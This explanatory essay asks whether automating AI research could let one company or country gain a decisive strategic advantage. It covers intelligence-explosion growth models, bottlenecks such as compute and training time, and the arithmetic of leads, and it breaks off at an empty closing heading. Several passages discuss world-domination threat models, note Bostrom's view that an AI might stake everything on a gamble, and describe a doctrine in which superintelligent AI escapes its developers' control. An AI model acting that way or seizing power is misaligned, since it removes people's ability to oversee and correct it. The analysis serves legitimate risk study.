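# Could Automated AI Research Let One Company or Country Outpace All Rivals?

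## What does it mean for one AI developer to outpace everyone else?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. The companies that build the strongest models already do a good deal of it, which has revived an old worry. Whoever automates this research first might improve their AI faster than everyone else, use the better systems to improve faster still, and end up so far ahead that no company or government could catch up or resist. Some researchers and officials take this possibility seriously enough to plan for it. Others expect rivals to catch up, as they usually have with earlier technologies.

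### How developers build AI systems, and what automation changes

A modern AI system, or model, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer runs a training algorithm on a large amount of data (text, code, and increasingly the model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers), and the algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. This work requires compute (computing hardware and time on it), good algorithms, good data, and researchers who decide what to try, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

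The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, while others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Open weights affect competition because rivals can build on the finished model instead of starting from scratch. Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In some economic models, the term covers all work, including physical work.

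Automating AI research means replacing human researchers with AI systems. This has gone furthest in programming. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. The paper estimates that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

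This workforce builds better AI systems, which then make the workforce itself better, creating a feedback loop. Better chips have long powered better chip-design tools in a similar loop, but people still did most of the designing. As AI systems take over more of the research, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in hardware. A developer can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas new chips require factories that take years to build. Several things slow the loop: good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three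 months or more regardless of its designers' skill.

### Three things people call a lead

People arguing about who is ahead in AI often switch between meanings of "lead." One is the clock-time lead, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If a laboratory will not match its rival's December capabilities until the following June, the rival has a clock-time lead of six months.

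A capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. At a steady pace of progress the two measures move together, and it is easy to treat them as one. They come apart when the pace changes. Suppose AI research automation made progress ten times faster and the follower stayed six months behind. The gap would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, although the calendar showed the same six months as before. (Whether the follower would stay six months behind is a separate matter, because faster research tools may help it too.)

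Power over others is the ability to take rivals' customers, outgrow their economies or defeat their armed forces. No benchmark measures it, and a large capability gap does not guarantee it. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger country failed to impose the outcome it wanted. The essay also cites North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently resisted outsiders' attempts at contact. The island is probably the weaker example, since modern states have little to gain there and could clearly overwhelm it.

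Modern states have no way to do so that they would find morally acceptable, and much of Mateusz's argument depends on that restriction.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme form of power a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any future attack. By that standard, a state that could ruin its rivals but could still be ruined in return would not qualify.

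By this definition, an actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its small early arsenal probably did not give it a decisive strategic advantage, but it did not try to use the bombs to dominate the world. Instead it proposed international control of atomic energy. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the plan failed once Stalin saw that the Western powers could outvote the Soviet Union. Bostrom argues that much of what holds people back in such a position would not hold back an AI system. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI system might.

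The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo makes the same distinction in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). A project that kept its AI under control might be able to take over the world but choose instead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Rivals would be only partly reassured, since they would have to plan for what the leader could do as well as what it promised.

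### From Good's machine to a race between states

The idea of runaway improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reprinted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In that passage, Good compared machines with people and did not consider whether the first machine's owner would also outpace other developers.

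Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this on a blog in late 2008, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" was their word for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson's nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out to build tools that would improve his own team's work. In 1968 the team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered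 that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools had not improved the minds of the people using them, which mattered most, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would be improving its own mind.

Their disagreement rested on different views of what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly accumulated content, much as New York is strong because of all the people and businesses in it, and a better-planned city in the desert would draw few of them away. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, and guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights to build a working artificial mind. If he was right, one team could find the missing piece and keep it to itself, whereas Hanson's view implied that no such single piece existed.

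How far one AI project could pull ahead depends a great deal on how much its rivals can copy. Yudkowsky argued that although knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3%, because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, whose gene pool never received the human improvements. Yudkowsky thought AI projects were more like species than countries, because they wrote their own code and borrowed little. Hanson expected more sharing, and pointed out in a live debate in 2011 that Edinburgh had gained from starting the Industrial Revolution early without taking over the world.

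Hanson granted that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to work on that possibility. Yudkowsky conceded that open-source chess programs had sped up progress by sharing improvements, and that this had moved him towards Hanson's view. But he thought sufficiently fast self-improvement would override everything else. A rival seven days behind cannot copy an advance if those seven days contain the decisive part of the intelligence explosion. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the leader improves faster than rivals can copy its advances.

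The leading AI developers are now companies with thousands of researchers and enormous capital spending, not the small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky imagined. That makes an unknown developer less likely to take the lead by surprise, but it also leaves fewer contenders, which was one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a single winner.

Bostrom's book brought the question from blogs into wider discussion. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

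Kokotajlo thinks there is at least a 30% chance that one AI project would gain the ability to dominate even if progress is gradual. He says he is not a historian, but he argues that on several occasions in the past 300 years one state could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier, because its ships or aircraft would have outclassed everything they met. If AI made change ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would equal 30 to 300 years of progress at the earlier pace. The argument is weaker for short leads. Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years, but his own multiplier gives 5 to 50, and only a speed-up of sixtyfold or more would produce a thirty-year advantage.

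In 2024 the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner turned all this into an argument about national strategy in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the series forecast AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later, which would give whoever had them a decisive military advantage. Mateusz says the case for racing became prominent that year. Soon afterwards, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

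### Who expects the first mover to dominate

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, largely by quoting public statements. Its writers work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, and at the AI company Conjecture. The paper ends with a call for international coordination.

Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. Aschenbrenner, the clearest case, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". On this view, the leader's advantage in AI grows by itself once research is automated, and the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that could disarm opponents with little loss to itself. The claim that the advantage grows by itself needs more support than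 it usually gets. Two projects that improve at the same exponential rate stay the same number of months apart, however high that rate is, so the lead in months grows only if the leader improves at a faster rate than its rival.

Those who hold the extinction doctrine, including Yudkowsky, largely accept the same claims about AI's speed and power but disagree about whether a developer could control a superintelligent system. If nobody can control it, its developer does not dominate anyone and gains nothing by building it first.

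People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of the work humans do now, faster and more cheaply, without upsetting the order of sovereign states. Many of them, such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, also expect slower progress. Amadori and colleagues admit that individuals often fit more than one doctrine. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under all three, for his essay about AI's benefits, his hope that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, and his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of civilisational catastrophe.

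The scheme groups the belief that nobody will dominate with the belief that AI will leave the basic order of things intact, but Hanson held only the first. He predicted that the world economy would double somewhere between every month and every year, and still expected the gains to spread among many actors. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, also treat the two questions separately. They think an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also think diffusion, the spread of technology from its developers to others, could preserve checks on power.

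### The chain of conditions

Five things have to be true for one company or country to outpace all rivals in the fullest sense. They are not independent, since faster progress gives rivals less time to copy the leader and governments less time to react. Still, a person can accept most of the five and reject the conclusion because they doubt one.

1. Automation must speed up AI progress a great deal, well beyond what better tools have done for research in the past.
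2. The head start must last while everyone else is automating too.
3. Rivals must fail to copy the leader's advances, whether by buying, imitating, hiring or stealing.
4. The lead must convert into wealth or force, which means getting past factories, customers and armies that move more slowly than software.
5. Rivals who see the lead coming must fail to stop it, by agreement, sabotage or war.

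## How far is AI research automated, and could that make progress explode?

How much automation can speed up AI progress is limited by how much of the research it covers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat generating and ranking research ideas as a separate stage from the experiments that follow. AI systems do a much larger share of the coding than of the ranking. Much of the disagreement about how fast progress could become is about whether the work humans still do is enough to hold back the rest.

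### What AI systems do inside the laboratories

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also reports that the typical engineer was by then contributing eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

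The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much human supervision it needed. Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report in their paper on the intelligence explosion that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in two instalments, in September and November. In the first, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work. But over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention,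 and high-level planning made up only a minimal part of their use.

In the November instalment, OpenAI estimated that its agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers keep back the tasks they expect agents to fail, agents could do less than 46% of all two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

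AI systems do best when someone else has set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Choosing what to try is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This rise on the same moments suggests that the models are getting better at choosing what to try. The 64% does not show that the best model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers,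 because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong.

In a more direct comparison in 2025, Wen and others asked AI systems to predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that the systems sometimes beat human experts.

The research group Epoch AI reported less favorable results in November 2026, after testing six models on tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmark results. A model can evidently lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects in everyday work. However, Epoch's staff mostly study the AI industry rather than build frontier models, so a laboratory might get more out of the same systems.

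### How much faster progress has become

All these figures measure activity, which can increase without models improving any faster. The best attempt to measure improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

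The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

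Even a real doubling would not show that automation caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers took up reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI agents contributed little to that speedup. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

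*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli means the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more of this compute, because otherwise their ideas have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute doubles too, twice the labour is enough, and much of the speedup comes from the extra compute. This argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and data on its actual spending on experiments would be better evidence.

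If AI progress became twice as fast, that would also imply a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that models improve through both better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in capabilities. If compute keeps growing as before, software progress must triple for total progress to double. If experiments depend equally on labour and compute, tripling software progress with no extra compute takes nine times the labour. After considering a range of assumptions and adjusting upward for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up of researchers, with wide uncertainty.

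Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times faster would double progress. Anthropic earlier estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, or something like fortyfold. If Anthropic was right, automation alone probably did not cause the doubling that METR measured.

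Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close to a tenfold estimate. But self-reports are weak evidence. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI tools had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who know about earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains, reported the smallest increase in value of any group.

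### When a growing workforce beats diminishing returns

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so a one-time doubling does not qualify. Economists have a simple model of when an explosion happens, and Chan and colleagues apply it to the case where AI systems do all the research.

Let S be the level of a developer's software, in the sense of how much it can get out of a fixed stock of hardware. Let L be the amount of research labour, and let g be the proportional growth rate of S. Then

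g = k · L^a · S^(−b)

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, so that doubling L multiplies the growth rate by 2^a. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^b.

While people do the research, L grows about as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it depends on the software. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then doubling S doubles L, and we can write L = cS for some constant c. Putting this into the first equation gives

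g = k · c^a · S^(a − b)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio a/b. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If r equals 1, progress continues at a steady exponential pace. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data for three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying numbers, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. At that starting rate, the second doubling would take 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0.

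For the growth rate to rise tenfold, S has to double about 8.5 times, since log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

About a year and a half after AI systems start doing all the research, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that when full automation begins, progress is no faster than it is now.

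The model cannot hold indefinitely. By the same formula, an endless series of doublings would take only about 19 months in total (4.5 / 0.24) and leave the software infinitely good, which is impossible. Computers have physical limits, so r must fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how much the software can improve before then.

The result is also very sensitive to r, and the estimates of r are imprecise. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress slows. If r were 0.73 and b stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. The nine doublings would then take about eight years instead of 17 months, and progress would end at less than a fifth of its starting pace.

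The estimates may be too high. They come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because there was more hardware to run them on. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could bias the result either way. And economists have tested such models mostly on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, not on ones that tens of millions of researchers joined at once.

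That number is arithmetically plausible. OpenAI's hardware can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That works out to about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, if OpenAI left no capacity for its customers. But many problems have to be solved in order, so many of these AI researchers may have nothing useful to do until others finish.

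On the other side, most estimates of r leave out improvements made after an AI model's main training, and those have been important lately. The formula also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. A thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find what one great one would, and if AI research is similar, better researchers would speed up progress more than the formula predicts.

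Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, and the central estimates favour that view. But those estimates apply to a situation where AI does all the research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are still some way from that.

### The work that AI cannot yet do

Computer scientists have long used a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies just as well to research. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

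1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if the automated part took no time at all, the rest would still take as long as before.

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if that part takes no time | Speed-up if that part goes ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

The middle column shows why people who agree about today's systems can expect very different futures. Automating half of the work only doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. So if automation proceeds steadily, most of the acceleration comes near the end, and a laboratory could automate 90% of its work without seeing anything that looks like an explosion.

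The law also makes some current figures hard to reconcile. If Anthropic's 26% of work with only high-level supervision used to take 26% of people's hours, doing it instantly would make research labour only 1.35 times as fast. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup would require eliminating nine-tenths of the old working time. Both could be right if AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still supervise closely.

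Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what happens if everything besides coding is a strict bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their total work, and therefore their useful code output, however fast AI writes code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as before. Either AI has sped up their other work too, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. The 800 fixes that no one would otherwise have made suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

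Anthropic expects the human share to be small. It argues that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up would then be about elevenfold if people keep 9% of the work, or a hundredfold if they keep 1%. As an example of AI running a whole project, the company cites agents that studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

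People would also shift their effort to the bottlenecks, and AI systems would keep learning to do more of that work. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks when AI improves hardware as well as software. There is no comparable empirical evidence on which research tasks will resist automation longest.

### Training runs that take months

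Some steps take time however clever the researchers are. If every improvement required a new training run of three months or more, a developer could produce at most about four generations a year. In the 17-month calculation above, the last four doublings take just over three months. By the time a model that began training at the start of that period was released, the best available software would be about 16 times better than when its training began.

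Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, and by using more efficient methods that shorten the training needed to reach a given level. It is unclear how far these methods can go. Data could also slow progress, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Useful data is easier to generate in AI research than in most fields, because an agent can change a training program, run it to see whether the change helped, and learn from the result. In biology, an agent would often have to wait for a physical experiment.

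### Whether experiments need more and more compute

Compute is the most serious obstacle to an explosion driven by software alone, which by definition has to happen on the developer's existing hardware. More AI researchers produce more ideas, but testing them uses the same chips that run the researchers. OpenAI already describes compute as a limit that may matter more as other limits disappear. Its researchers ran more experiments per person during 2026, but its compute also grew, so the increase does not show what automation could do without more compute.

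Whether automated research could make progress explode depends heavily on how large an experiment must be to be informative. Suppose a developer has enough compute for a hundred experiments a month, each a hundredth the size of its biggest training run, and then finds an algorithm that gets the same result from half the compute. The old experiments now need half as much compute, but the developer will also use the algorithm to make its biggest training run more powerful. If experiments must keep pace with that run to be informative, each one will need as much compute as before. The developer will still get only a hundred informative experiments a month, however many AI researchers are waiting for results. Chan and colleagues report, from work by Whitfill and Wu, that the limited data available imply no software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments do have to keep pace in this way.

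If small experiments are good enough, the obstacle mostly goes away. For years, researchers have predicted how large models will perform by training much smaller ones and extending the trend. Better predictions would let them test more ideas on the same hardware. But some ideas show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small gains with little, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have overlooked it.

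Choosing experiments better would help in either case. An AI that could rule out enough bad ideas in advance to halve the number of experiments would in effect double the hardware available for them. The predictions that Wen and others tested are a step toward this. It is unclear whether they would hold up at the frontier, where one experiment can occupy thousands of chips and a wrong choice is expensive.

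METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Even if no bottleneck appeared, Anthropic would have kept buying chips during that year, so the result would not show what happens when the amount of hardware stays fixed. Answering that would require records of how AI companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and the companies have published few of them.

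## Does a head start grow or shrink when everyone speeds up?

If automation makes AI research ten times faster, the leading developer will benefit first, but its rivals are automating too, and everyone can use published research. Whether the leader ends up further ahead depends on how much of the speed-up it keeps to itself and on whether the lead is measured in months or in capability. Kokotajlo argued that gradual progress could still let one project dominate, but he later found that he had mixed up two ways of counting.

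### Thirty years at industrial speed

Kokotajlo borrowed Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, if a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. No country ever got thirty years ahead, because several powers stayed near the front and kept each other in check, but leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology.

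People often objected that one project would then have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that a project can use everything that others publish on top of what it keeps secret. If the world has published 1,000 useful ideas, and the leader has 50 secret ones and the runner-up has 20, the leader works with 1,050 ideas and the runner-up with 1,020, even though the leader discovered only a small part of the total.

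He also expected the secrets to last long enough. People would still do most of the leaking and spying, so neither would become 10 to 100 times faster just because AI research did. (The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.) Investors or a parent company could cover the costs in the meantime, as DeepMind's parent company was then doing.

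Kokotajlo thought that uniting the other projects to shut the leader out would be harder than imposing a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage, though this uses the word "project" very loosely, as he partly admitted.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

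In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew the argument, in which he had treated a lead measured in secret ideas as if it were a lead measured in time.

In Kokotajlo's toy model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to hoard or share each one. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. If every project hoards everything, the leader's lead in ideas keeps growing, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

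Now suppose the leader's own researchers produce only 10% of its new ideas, and the other 90% come from public discoveries. This is like a strong wind behind both cars supplying most of their acceleration. The distance between them grows only a little, but both cars are going much faster, so the second one covers that distance in far less time.

For example, a leader that is 90 ideas ahead of a rival gaining 30 ideas a year has a three-year lead. Suppose shared progress then speeds up, so that the rival gains 300 ideas a year. The leader gains the same shared ideas and stays 90 ahead, but the rival now needs only 0.3 years, about four months, to reach the leader's present position. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas.

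A tenfold speed-up cuts the lead needed for dominance from thirty years to three, but it also cuts the leader's actual lead from three years to 0.3, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. The original argument therefore fails even on its own assumptions. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

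The leader could still rebuild its lead if it did enough of the research itself. In the simplest case, the pace has stopped rising and the rival has only public ideas to work with. A leader that produces 10% of the new ideas and hides them all then gains about 1.3 months on the rival each year, and one that produces and hides 30% gains about five. Kokotajlo thinks that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. At that share, the lead would grow by about 15 months in three years, which is within his range of 0.3 to 3 years. But the rival would presumably have secrets of its own, which would slow the lead's growth.

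### Two developers on the same path

If developers don't share their advances, a lead that stays fixed in months can still become a much larger gap in capability when everyone speeds up. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and capability doubles every year. (Capability here could mean the amount of research a given set of chips can do.) The leader is then 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower. If progress becomes ten times faster for both, capability doubles every 1.2 months. Three months now contain 2.5 doublings, so the leader is still three months ahead but is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as capable.

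The ratio keeps rising after that only if progress keeps accelerating. In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, a project's growth rate depends only on how good its software already is. Two projects with the same hardware therefore go through the same stages with a fixed delay, whatever the value of r, the returns to research effort. The value of r determines the size of the capability gap. The table starts, as before, with software that doubles every 4.5 months, and it gives the leader a three-month lead.

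| Returns to research effort (r) | Leader's software relative to the follower's, at the start | After the leader's software has doubled nine times | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (the ratio of the averages used earlier, 1.40 and 1.01) | 1.6 times | about 14 times | 3 months |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 3 months |
| 0.73 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 3 months |

According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine holds that once AI does the research, any gap in capabilities "could only grow over time". The ratio between two equally equipped projects grows only if r is above 1. If r equals 1, the leader's advantage still grows in absolute terms. For example, a leader with 1.6 million AI researchers against a rival's 1 million is ahead by 600,000, and once both have grown tenfold, it is ahead by 6 million. The larger gap might matter for some purposes, but the ratio is the same.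 The lead in time doesn't grow in any of the three cases.

### When only the leader has automated

The dominance argument sounds most convincing during the period when one developer has automated its research and the others have not. Suppose the two developers from before, three months apart with capability doubling every year, each get the tenfold speed-up all at once when their AI can do all the research. The leader gets it three months before its rival, and by the end of those three months it is 5.7 times as capable as the rival, up from 1.19 times.

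At its old pace, the rival would need two and a half years to make the 2.5 doublings that separate it from the leader. But it is now crossing the threshold too, so it speeds up tenfold and reaches the leader's present position in three months. The ratio between them stays at 5.7 for as long as both continue at that faster pace.

The gap closes again if progress levels off. Suppose the methods available to both developers stop yielding gains after five doublings. The leader reaches that limit six months after automating, and the rival catches up three months later. If progress returned to its old pace instead of stopping, the ratio would go back to 1.19. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives one reason to expect some levelling off. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of compute on those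 tasks. If only the second improves, the tasks that AI still cannot do eventually limit overall progress, and they would hold up the leader while its rival narrowed the gap.

However, levelling off might come too late to help the rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so much that the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three months. A rival on the same path but three months behind would be halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top. If the leader could do something decisive with such systems in three months, it would matter little that the rival then caught up.

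Three months could also be long enough for the leader to change the race, for instance by securing more of the world's chips. Hardware matters more after full automation because chips then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, a rival with equally good staff and half the compute works at 73% of the leader's pace. If AI does all the work and half the compute also means half the labour, the figure drops to 50%. The rival would then need a year to repeat the leader's first six months of progress after automating. If it started three months late, it would finish nine months behind, and each further month of the leader's progress would add another month to the gap. In this case, the claim that the gap could only grow is right in months as well as in capability, provided the rival cannot copy anything.

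A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to this danger, which depends on how much compute goes into a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has five times China's compute but leads by only three to six months. Both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so a government that merged its companies' efforts could change the race quickly without building new chips.

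### How fast copying speeds up

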